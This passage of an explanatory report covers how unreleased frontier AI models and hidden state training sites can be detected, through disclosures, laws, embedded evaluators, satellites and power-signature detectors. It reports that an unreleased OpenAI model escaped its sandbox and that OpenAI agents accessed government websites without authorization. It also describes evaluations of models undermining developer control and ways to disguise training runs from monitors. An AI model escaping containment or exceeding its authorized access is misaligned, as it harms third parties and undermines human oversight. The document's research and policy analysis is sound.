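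Classified collection could fill some of these gaps. A source inside Z.ai or Moonshot could say whether the company had a better model than the one it sold, and intercepted messages might contain its internal test scores. Those scores would need the same caution as the published ones, since leaked questions can mislead a company's own staff too. Training records would show whether the questions had leaked and when each model was finished. Stealing the weights of an unreleased model would reveal the most, because CAISI could then run it on the same benchmarks as V4 and compare the results.

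Secret sources add much less when anyone can download the model. CAISI published its estimate for V4 within eight days of the model's release.

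## Unreleased models at American labs

CAISI could assess DeepSeek's V4 within eight days because anyone could download it. The OpenAI model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid motion that had been open for about 90 years, was unreleased, so nobody outside the company could assess it. OpenAI announced the proof on September 8, 2026, and Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) dates the release of GPT-6 Astra, the company's best public model at the time, to the same week. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) calls the unreleased model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". Trackers had no data on it, so every public ranking of AI models was missing a stronger model than those it listed.

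### Three results from models that outsiders could not test

| Result | First public sign of the model | Age of the model | Time from result to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | The announcement of the proof | In training for 8 days when it found the proof | 3 days |
| OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts | The Navier–Stokes announcement | In training since at least 39 days before publication | Unknown |
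| Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm | Possibly a post in August | Unknown | 11 days |

Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations to design aircraft and forecast the weather. Mathematicians wanted to know whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time. The proof shows that it can when a smooth outside force acts on it. OpenAI had been training the model since August 28. On September 1 the company set groups of AI agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. A group of about 10,000 agents finished the Navier–Stokes proof on September 5, 88 hours after the first agents started.

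The model may have been older than the August 28 date suggests. By September 1, four days later, OpenAI had already noticed a "step change" in its performance, so the company was probably further training a base model it had built earlier. The announcement doesn't give a date for that base model, and parts of the model could have been many months old.

Outsiders had little chance of detecting the effort, because a job that small would disappear among ordinary customer traffic. The Navier–Stokes agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, or about 35 billion a day. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's customers use at least 3 trillion a day, about 85 times as many, though the two figures may count tokens differently. OpenAI executives put the cost of the proof in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), while the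 Abilene campus cost about $31 billion.

In its last big announcement about training, on August 18, OpenAI said it was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Ten days later it was training the Navier–Stokes model. The pause may have covered only some of its work, but an outsider who relied on the announcement would have expected OpenAI's best model not to improve for a while.

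On October 6 OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an internal frontier model and links to the Navier–Stokes announcement, so they probably came from the same model or a later version. This release was better evidence of the model's general ability than one proof, because OpenAI also disclosed how many problems the model had tried. It attempted roughly 4,000, and OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. That is about one family for every eleven problems, though a family need not correspond to a single problem. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive subscription.

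Anyone can check the proofs, and OpenAI supplied many of them in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step. But OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems, and outsiders could not give the model their own. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that researchers objected to the closed model.

Anthropic disclosed much less about the model behind its 3-SAT algorithm. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time this takes must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this hypothesis with a faster algorithm. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with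 no human input, and Anthropic published it on October 27. The model used 14 million output tokens, while OpenAI's agents used about nine thousand times as many on Navier–Stokes.

Anthropic did not give the model's name or age. In August, it had described an "unreleased research version of Claude" that found a new bound related to the Riemann zeta function, a central object in number theory. If the same model found the 3-SAT algorithm, it was at least six weeks old by then. If not, Anthropic had at least two unreleased research models.

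### The delay before release

Companies usually announce when the public gets a model but not when their own staff could first use it.

Astra is a partial exception. On August 7 OpenAI said it could not rule out that the upcoming model had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's definition of that level includes carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general instruction. OpenAI had evidently evaluated a working version by then, so at least a month passed before the September release. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which OpenAI published in that interval, also credited an internal version of Astra with new results.

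OpenAI also held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said on September 28 that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior.

Other delays became public only in court. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reported that Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board's safety committee, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said it had also asked many times for more information before a final review.

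A careful company will keep a worrying model out of public view for longer than a careless one. If Epoch's index rises by 14 points a year, a two-month delay hides a little over two points of progress, which is within the margin of error of many individual scores. The gap between public and unreleased models may have been much larger in September, because the Navier–Stokes model was such a large advance.

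The delay also matters for safety, because staff can use a model long before customers do. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, argued this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version shortly before release. Such testing would miss incidents that arise much earlier in development, and Apollo gives the example of one involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

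### How outsiders get a partial view

| Route | Who sees the details | Who controls what the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Company posts | Company staff | The company |
| Securities filings | The company and its advisers | The company, within securities law |
| Incident reports | The company, and the owner of any outside system involved | Either of them |
| Departing staff | The person who leaves | That person, within any confidentiality agreement |
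| METR at Anthropic | Six METR staff | METR, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | The assessors, within agreed limits | The assessors, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The developer, which may redact what it publishes |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State regulators | The developer, which may redact what it publishes |
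| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA and other federal agencies | The agencies, which keep the tests classified |

Company posts are the most informative source on what an unreleased model can do, but companies have more reason to publish successes than failures. OpenAI said it made one such announcement to inform the world about the pace of AI progress. That may be true, but the announcement was also good advertising.

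Securities filings are more dependable because a company can be liable for misleading investors. Anthropic disclosed in an October 2026 filing that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. That is good evidence of how heavily Anthropic relies on its own models, but filings are unlikely to give each model's name and abilities, because investors don't need them.

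### Incidents and departures

Incidents sometimes force a company to mention a model it would otherwise have kept quiet about. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes failures during limited internal use of a model trained to work on tasks for a long time. OpenAI paused access because its existing tests had not caught the failures.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. This was its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The company had disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorization, Beaumont reported. Trackers could infer from the pause that OpenAI had stronger models in training, but not how strong they were.

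Incidents like these are unusual because people outside the AI company may hold some of the evidence. If an agent enters somebody else's website, the owner's server logs may record the visit, and the owner can publish them without asking the company. But the owner would see only what the agent did there, and might not know which company's agent it was, let alone which model.

People who leave a laboratory can also provide information about it. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September 2026 former researchers' warnings spread widely online and several employees resigned. Around the same time, news leaked of an all-hands meeting at which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies. Such accounts help show how worried insiders are, but they are poor evidence of what a model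 can do, because former staff usually have to protect technical secrets and those who speak out may be more worried than those who stay.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside evaluators with access to a laboratory's internal models can replace some of this guesswork. METR had such access before the 2026 disputes over pauses. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and information about how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report, and the companies approved which non-public information the public report could contain. METR published it in May, so it described models that had been the best inside those companies two months or more earlier.

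METR has also checked what Anthropic leaves out of its own publications. METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers, and judged the redactions on four criteria, including whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Readers still couldn't see the passages, but they no longer had to rely only on Anthropic's word that the omissions were reasonable.

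In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. OpenAI began a more limited arrangement a month later, although Altman had promised evaluators "employee level" access on September 12, matching a pledge from Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but he welcomed the program and thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners.

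Details from two of the assessors show how much the access varies. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors, during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's internal tests catch problems such as deception and manipulation.

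Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This is valuable because OpenAI can redact confidential information. If Apollo can say it never saw a particular training run, readers won't mistake its silence for reassurance.

Embedded evaluators may still give public trackers little information. OpenAI's assessors are looking for dangerous behavior, so they have no particular reason to publish an unreleased model's scores or the date it finished training. A company would also have good commercial reasons to keep those details confidential.

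### What state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a report. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. OpenAI (2026) is a framework meant to show how the company complies with this law and the European Union's code of practice.

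One provision directly addresses unreleased models. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months by default. The office must keep these summaries confidential. In published documents, developers may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but they must say what kind of information they removed and why.

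The Navier–Stokes model is an example of how much labs can leave unreported under these rules. Solving a mathematics problem is not a safety incident, and OpenAI did not have to publish a report on a model it had not released. The next summary to the state would have mentioned the model only if OpenAI had assessed its catastrophic risks. OpenAI disclosed the September incidents even though they may not have met the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly involves death, injury or a catastrophic risk.

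SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report serious dangers to the state attorney general or federal authorities. That gives officials another source of information, but the protection doesn't cover telling a newspaper what a new model can do.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, applies to developers of a similar size and sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. Both laws should therefore improve officials' knowledge of accidents much more than the public's knowledge of capabilities.

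### From the 10²⁶ rule to Executive Order 14409

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations to report on the training, their safety test results and how they protected the weights. A draft regulation in September 2024 would have required quarterly reports that also covered training planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department finished the regulation.

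The threshold was high when Biden chose it, but many more models would exceed it today. If the Abilene campus ran its chips as efficiently as DeepSeek did for V3, it would perform 10²⁶ operations in about three and a half days. If the Navier–Stokes model was above the threshold and OpenAI had planned its training by midsummer, the government would probably have learned of it before the training started. The law behind the rule generally keeps such reports confidential, so the public would not have known.

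Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, is voluntary and covers less. It sets up a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access to such a model before they first release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

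The deadline depends on a model's release, so a company could keep a model for its own staff indefinitely without reaching it. A model that excelled at mathematics or biology but not at hacking would not be covered. Because the threshold is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the Navier–Stokes model was covered.

The Federation objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes having federally funded research centers such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess models, since they don't depend on money from the developers. This would make the government's judgments more reliable but would not make them public.

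### Why US agencies can't simply spy on the labs

An intercepted message between OpenAI engineers could have revealed the new model on August 28, but American law largely bars American agencies from this kind of spying.

Executive Order 12333, the main set of rules for US intelligence since 1981, treats a company incorporated in the United States as a "United States person" unless a foreign government directs and controls it. The order bars the CIA, the NSA and similar agencies from collecting foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about the domestic activities of US persons. It also bars the CIA from almost all electronic surveillance on American soil. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, wiretapping someone inside the country for intelligence purposes generally requires a court to find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and OpenAI and Anthropic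 are neither.

Agencies can still pick up information about American laboratories by accident. If the NSA intercepted a Chinese official's message about a stolen OpenAI document, it could learn what the document contained. But it would normally have to hide OpenAI's name in its reports unless readers needed the name to understand the intelligence.

The order does allow agencies to collect information with the consent of the person concerned, and the government learns about unreleased models mostly this way. OpenAI briefed officials before it released its first reasoning model. CAISI has tested models for American companies under voluntary agreements, and Executive Order 14409 adds the NSA's benchmark. Executives also talk to the White House directly. Beaumont reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was expected to meet President Trump there on September 29, while the training pause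 was still in force.

Cooperation gives officials better information than most spying would, since a company can hand over the model itself. But the company decides what to offer and when. If officials don't trust a company's account, they can ask Congress for a law, or use subpoenas where an existing law allows them. Secretly reading the company's messages would probably make it stop cooperating, and the findings would be classified, so they wouldn't help public trackers.

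### What foreign spies may know first

Foreign intelligence services face no such limits. DiMolfetta reported that experts at a House Intelligence Committee hearing in July 2026 warned that spies were targeting American AI laboratories. Some witnesses were former officials who may not have seen current intelligence, and a general warning isn't evidence that any particular theft succeeded.

Some thefts have been confirmed. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and stolen details of staff discussions about its technology. OpenAI had told its employees and board but not the public, which learned of the breach more than a year after it happened. Executives believed that the hacker had no ties to a foreign government. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage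 for copying confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers.

It is much easier for a spy to learn that a stronger model exists than to steal it. The model's weights are an enormous file on guarded servers, whereas hundreds of people may know that a new model has done something remarkable. The Navier–Stokes work started with a rumor, which OpenAI's researchers heard on September 1, that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. OpenAI later traced the rumor to work by Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. A foreign agent in the same social circles could have heard it the same day.

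That agent's report would also have been wrong. When OpenAI contacted the two men after finishing its own proof, it learned that they had solved a related problem about frictionless fluids, not Navier–Stokes. A foreign government can learn of a breakthrough through gossip well before it is announced, but the government needs documents or test results to find out what the breakthrough is.

No public evidence shows that China or any other country knew about the Navier–Stokes model before September 8. But an intelligence service that was reading OpenAI's internal messages would have had up to eleven days' notice. It could also have known more than the US government, whose agencies would have had to wait for OpenAI to tell them.

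## Whether a state could hide a frontier training project

OpenAI kept its Navier–Stokes model out of public view without having to hide a building. A government that wanted to train a model in secret might also have to hide the site from foreign intelligence agencies and public trackers. No such project has come to light, but suppose a government gathers AI chips at an undisclosed site and trains a large language model there.

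A hidden site could hold 10,000 or 100,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). If its chips worked as efficiently as DeepSeek's did on V3, 10,000 H100e could repeat the pre-training of V4-Pro in about five weeks. CAISI judged V4-Pro to be about eight months behind the best American models. In the same five weeks, 100,000 H100e could perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which California's SB 53 starts to apply.

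Monitors would probably find the following if the operator did nothing to disguise the site:

| Evidence | 10,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Unusual cooling equipment, near the limit of the method | A large cooling plant, a substation and months of construction |
| Power records | A steady load like that of many factories | A load that few customers match |
| Chip records | Too few chips to notice | Still fewer than the error in the totals |
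| Network traffic | A weak signal | A weak signal |
| Human sources | Perhaps a few hundred people who know | Probably hundreds of builders as well |

### Looking for 10,000 H100e

*How to Catch a GPU* assumes that a site of this size draws about 10 MW, but the figure depends on the chips. With H100s it would be about 13 MW. The same capacity would need about 8 MW at Abilene's ratio of computing to power, and about 21 MW at the ratio of Huawei's Horinger campus. A Chinese project using Huawei chips would therefore be easier to find than one using smuggled Blackwells.

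Removing 10 MW of heat usually takes cooling towers or large chillers, even though the computers fit in about 2,000 square meters. That much cooling equipment is unusual for a building that small and could reveal the site. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. This clue disappears quickly as sites get smaller. A site of 1,000 H100e can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100e fit in a 12-meter container.

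The evidence that imagery can reveal data centers as small as 10 MW is thin, because it comes mostly from one image classifier, written by Joshua Clymer. The classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. The largest of those four was 3.2 MW, so the real limit could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW. Recognizing a data center in a chosen picture is also much easier than searching a country. If a classifier wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce about 1,000 false leads.

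A utility could see a 10 MW load that barely changed between day and night, but it couldn't tell from the load alone what the customer was doing. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with an average capacity of 75 MW. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 MW, and that is probably an undercount. A foreign agency would also need the utility's cooperation, or access to its computers, to see the records. If the site generated its own electricity, the utility would have no record of the load.

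Chip records are too imprecise to rule out such a site. *How to Catch a GPU* cites Epoch data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. The paper predicts that more work would explain most of the rest but leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for 100 sites of this size.

Intercepting the site's network traffic would also reveal little. The chips in a training run exchange data constantly, but that data stays inside the building, and the traffic in and out is modest and irregular. Intercepted messages between engineers or suppliers could reveal far more, though outsiders can't estimate how likely an agency is to get them. Agencies can also use instruments that detect vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions. These have to be near the building, so *How to Catch a GPU* calls this method "a confirmation tool, not a search tool".

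Human sources may offer the best chance of detecting a project of this size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counted the people developers credited for their models and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. Those lists probably omit builders and suppliers. If each person who knew about a secret project had a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing it in a given year, a project with 287 people would have about a 25% chance of a leak that year, and one with 1,254 people about 71%. The leak rate is invented, and a government would choose and watch its staff carefully, so the real chance could be much lower. It will also fall if AI does more of the engineering and fewer people need to know.

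### Looking for 100,000 H100e

Abilene's eight buildings average about 127,000 H100e each, so the larger site would look like one of them, but slightly smaller. It would need about 80 MW with Abilene's chips or about 130 MW with H100s. Satellite images would show the construction, the substation and a long row of cooling units, and Epoch could estimate the site's capacity as it does for American sites.

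Someone would still have to find a frontier training site. Epoch AI needed a newspaper's tip to find Amazon's buildings in Mississippi. Its database covered about 15% of the world's AI compute when it opened in late 2025, and it still covers less than half. An intelligence agency that regularly photographs a whole country could search without a tip, but outsiders don't know how well such searches work. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that hiding even a site of this size would be difficult, but that observers could not fully rule it out.

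Chip records can't show whether a state is hiding such a project either. A million unexplained chips would be enough for ten such sites. The 90% interval for Epoch's estimate of smuggled chips spans 13 times as many chips as the whole project would use. Counts of Chinese-made chips have been no better. If the official American estimate of Huawei's 2025 output was meant to cover everything the company made, it was too low by enough computing power for about four such sites.

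Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined whether a state could put 100,000 H100e on the seabed. They found it possible only for a well-funded state that cared more about secrecy than about cost or speed. The cluster would need 150 to 200 MW, which is manageable because undersea cables already carry gigawatts, and seawater would cool it. But existing underwater data centers are far smaller. Microsoft's Project Natick, which ran off the Orkney islands from 2018 to 2020, drew 240 kilowatts.

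Repairs are the worst obstacle. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If failures rose in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 H100s would stop about every half hour. Technicians fix many of these faults by hand, for example by reseating a connector or cleaning dust off a fiber, and they can't do that inside a sealed capsule on the seabed. Fewer than 1% of Natick's servers failed in two years, but none of them contained the kind of chips used to train large models.

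Monitors would have their best chance of detecting an undersea site while the state was building it or raising capsules for repair. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay large enough power cables. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot one that has stopped. Once the site was running, thermal satellites would probably notice it only in calm, shallow water. Underwater microphones would have to be within about 5 to 20 km, usually inside the state's territorial waters, and would pick up an electrical hum that ships and wind farms also make. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites and disguised industrial buildings more likely because technicians could reach the machines, so an agency with limited resources should search on land first.

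### The power signature of training

An agency that finds a suspicious building still has to work out what the chips inside are doing. In most large training runs, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, pause to exchange results, and start again about once a second. The site's power use rises and falls with this cycle. Chips that answer users' questions handle a constantly changing mix of requests, so their power use has no steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that looks for the training rhythm in readings from one power meter that the operator doesn't control.

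The rhythm drifts, because one slow chip or congested cable delays every step. The detector therefore follows a changing frequency, using a method from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and measures how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies. Then it finds the path through the frames with the highest score:

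score = (sum of signal strengths along the path − number of frequency steps the path takes) ÷ 36

The signal strength is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the variation at one frequency and the median for that frame. A frequency about seven times as strong as the median therefore contributes about 2. A path that jumps between random peaks loses a point for every step. In one example, a simulated site that only served users scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

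In simulations, the detector caught at least 96% of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute windows. A day has 288 such windows, so an innocent site would cause about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined each day's results into a single result, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%.

The detector still caught at least 95% of the training in 43 of 46 settings that tested eight ways an operator might disguise a run. Only an extremely irregular training schedule hid most of the five-minute windows, and it made the model learn less efficiently. One version needed 267% more compute to reach the same result, and the detector caught every such run within six hours. Another needed 93% more, and 13% of those runs escaped detection for a whole day. An operator would choose the second version because it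 needs less compute and is harder to detect. Retuning the training reduced its extra compute to 81%.

Needing almost twice as much compute could make the hypothetical project easier to find. The operator of a 10,000 H100e site would have to train for nearly twice as long or use about 19,000 H100e, which would draw nearly twice as much power. But Kimpson and colleagues measured the penalty on a model with 30 million parameters, and V4-Pro has about 50,000 times as many, so the penalty could be much larger or smaller for a frontier model.

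The power readings were also simulated. Other work with a regular cycle could set off the detector, and batteries between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm. More importantly, the method can't find an unknown site, because somebody has to install a meter there that takes at least two readings a second. A typical billing meter records one every 15 minutes or every hour.

### What a treaty would add

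A government is unlikely to let a rival put meters in its data centers unless an agreement requires it. If an agreement required governments to declare their AI sites, finding a large undeclared site would be enough to show a violation, whatever its chips were doing.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six ways of checking compliance that could back one another up. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that read the data passing between them, and sensors that measure power or other physical signals. The others are national intelligence, whistleblower programs and interviews with staff. Much of the technology still needs development. The methods that rely on people could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. The paper treats satellite images and public information only as supplements, because they would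 be unlikely to reveal a well-hidden site.

Many verification researchers prefer tracking chips to searching for data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that fewer than 20 factories make AI chips. It also notes that AI used less than a fifth of data center electricity in 2024, so inspectors who visited every large data center would mostly find other work, some of it on secret government networks. Tracking each new chip from the factory would prevent a state from using new production to build a hidden cluster, but inspectors would still have to locate chips sold before the agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a secret factory for frontier chips as infeasible for now, but predicts that this will change if agreements have to cover smaller amounts of compute.

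It also predicts that the search for hidden chips will fail before other kinds of monitoring do. Inspectors can watch a declared site or track a new chip whatever the size of the project, but a small hidden site looks like an ordinary building. Intelligence agencies would therefore probably have to do much of the searching. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies.

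### Gigawatt sites and distributed training

Epoch AI argues that a country could not keep a gigawatt data center secret as the United States did with the Manhattan Project. A site like Abilene takes around two years and a few thousand construction workers to build, and anyone can buy satellite images of it. No satellites photographed the Manhattan Project's factories, and most Americans knew nothing about the project, though the Soviet Union learned a great deal about the bomb from spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs. Satellites would now make a gigawatt project hard to hide from the public too.

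Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* also found that a training run doesn't need one giant campus. It describes a 10 GW run across about two dozen sites (a dozen in the subtitle), spread over thousands of kilometers. The aim was to find enough electricity, and Epoch expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites before they train this way.

This finding weakens the argument about secrecy much less than it first appears to:

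| Project | Sites | Power per site |
|---|---|---|
| 10 GW run in Epoch's study | 12 to 24 | 420 to 830 MW |
| 100,000 H100s in small clusters | 20 | 6 MW |
| 10 GW run in equally small clusters | about 1,700 | 6 MW |

Each site in Epoch's study would be at least half as large as Abilene was in November 2026, so foreign satellites would have many large targets instead of one. Hiding 10 GW would take about 1,700 small buildings.

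Distributed training matters much more for the hypothetical project of 100,000 H100e. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers 20 sites of 5,000 H100s, with each site drawing about as much power as 5,500 American homes, and suggests that a state trying to evade an agreement could easily afford a 30% increase in cost. Each site would be below 10 MW, the level at which there is good evidence that imagery works. But each would also need chips, staff and a connection to the others, so human sources and interception might have more chances to discover the project than if it were in one building.

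Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz think fears about distributed training are overstated because only about a dozen companies own the data centers involved, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. This is a good argument that governments can regulate companies, but it is weaker when a state is hiding its own project, because the state could order those companies to keep quiet. Training on computers scattered across the public internet is a more distant concern. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds that such efforts are growing about twentyfold a year but are unlikely to reach frontier amounts of compute this decade.

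### Deterrence that depends on watching rivals

Some strategists want governments to prevent dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, which requires knowing that the projects exist. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no great power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect rivals to begin with espionage and move on to covert tampering, open cyberattacks and, in the worst case, strikes on data centers. Each state would know this and so hold back from seeking sole control. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that a nuclear attack would bring a ruinous attack in return.

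Hendrycks and colleagues think that states can monitor one another's AI projects effectively. They write that a single undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would let a state spy on most AI companies, and that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centers. They also propose threatening sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. They are probably right that satellites can easily detect gigawatt sites, but their claim overstates how easily satellites can detect a site with 10,000 H100 equivalents.

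In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons why states may not see enough:

- Chips, computing power and data centers are incomplete measures of progress, because a new algorithm, model design or way of learning from data can matter as much. He cites DeepSeek's R1, which took many officials by surprise.
- A laboratory could make a breakthrough and use it before its rivals understood what had happened.
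- Many laboratories do this work, some of them at several sites, so agencies have a lot to watch.
- Spying can itself provoke a rival, since an agent who measures its progress could also steal its methods.

Arnold worries that American officials might see China stockpiling chips, order sabotage, and later learn that the chips were for a national cloud service, or that they might miss a powerful new model design and do nothing.

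Even a good detector would raise many false alarms if secret projects were rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 monitored sites were secretly training models. A detector with the five-minute rates from the power study, 96% detection and 1% false alarms, would flag 96 of those sites and 99 others. A day-long test that caught 87% of the runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, would flag 87 of the secret sites and about 10 others. But a government that feared an imminent breakthrough might not wait for the longer test.

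*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the trigger for sabotage is also hard to observe. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, but their power use might look the same as a chatbot service's. MIRI also finds the plan for inspections circular, because a state would have to threaten a rival for crossing a line that it couldn't monitor without the inspections. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of large amounts of compute. Outsiders could observe those more easily, but such a line would also block a lot of harmless work. That drawback is easier to accept for an organization that wants to stop advanced AI development altogether.

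Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied in the same magazine, which Hendrycks edits. They accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could lead to conflict, but say these dangers would exist in any race to superintelligence. They argue that MAIM would reduce them through agreed steps of escalation, talks between rivals and, eventually, inspections. They also say that in most projections automated research would take months to years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They do not think a trigger has to be precise. American generals have warned that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested the warning.

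Hendrycks and Khoja are right that abandoning MAIM would not make rivals easier to observe. But that doesn't show states can observe each other well enough for MAIM to work, and a policy of acting on what they see makes their mistakes more harmful. The evidence on speed is mixed. OpenAI had the Navier–Stokes proof before most outsiders knew the model existed, but the model probably built on an older one, and a mathematical proof is far from control of superintelligence.

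### Why new research ideas leave almost no physical trace

Better monitoring would help least with detecting new research ideas. A chip has a serial number and a buyer and uses electricity whenever it runs, but a better training method might be a few lines of code that an engineer can test on a handful of chips and then remember. Kimpson and colleagues measured the overhead of their evasion methods on a single Nvidia A100, an experiment too small for a satellite or utility to notice. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this difference, contrasting physical chips with the "intangible aspects of algorithms and data".

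Developers have to test promising ideas on larger models, and DeepSeek is thought to have run hundreds of experiments before it trained V3. But these experiments can run in the same buildings as a developer's other work, so a monitor might see that the chips were training something without learning that a new method was involved.

A more efficient training method can also make a project much harder to find. An efficiency gain like V3's over Llama 3.1 405B would let a state do with about 9,000 H100e what had previously taken 100,000. The project could then move from a site that satellites would show clearly to one near the limit of what they can find. Lower treaty limits would not solve this. One proposal would monitor any cluster above 16 H100s, but 16 H100s use only about as much electricity as 18 American homes, so inspectors would have to know where every chip was.

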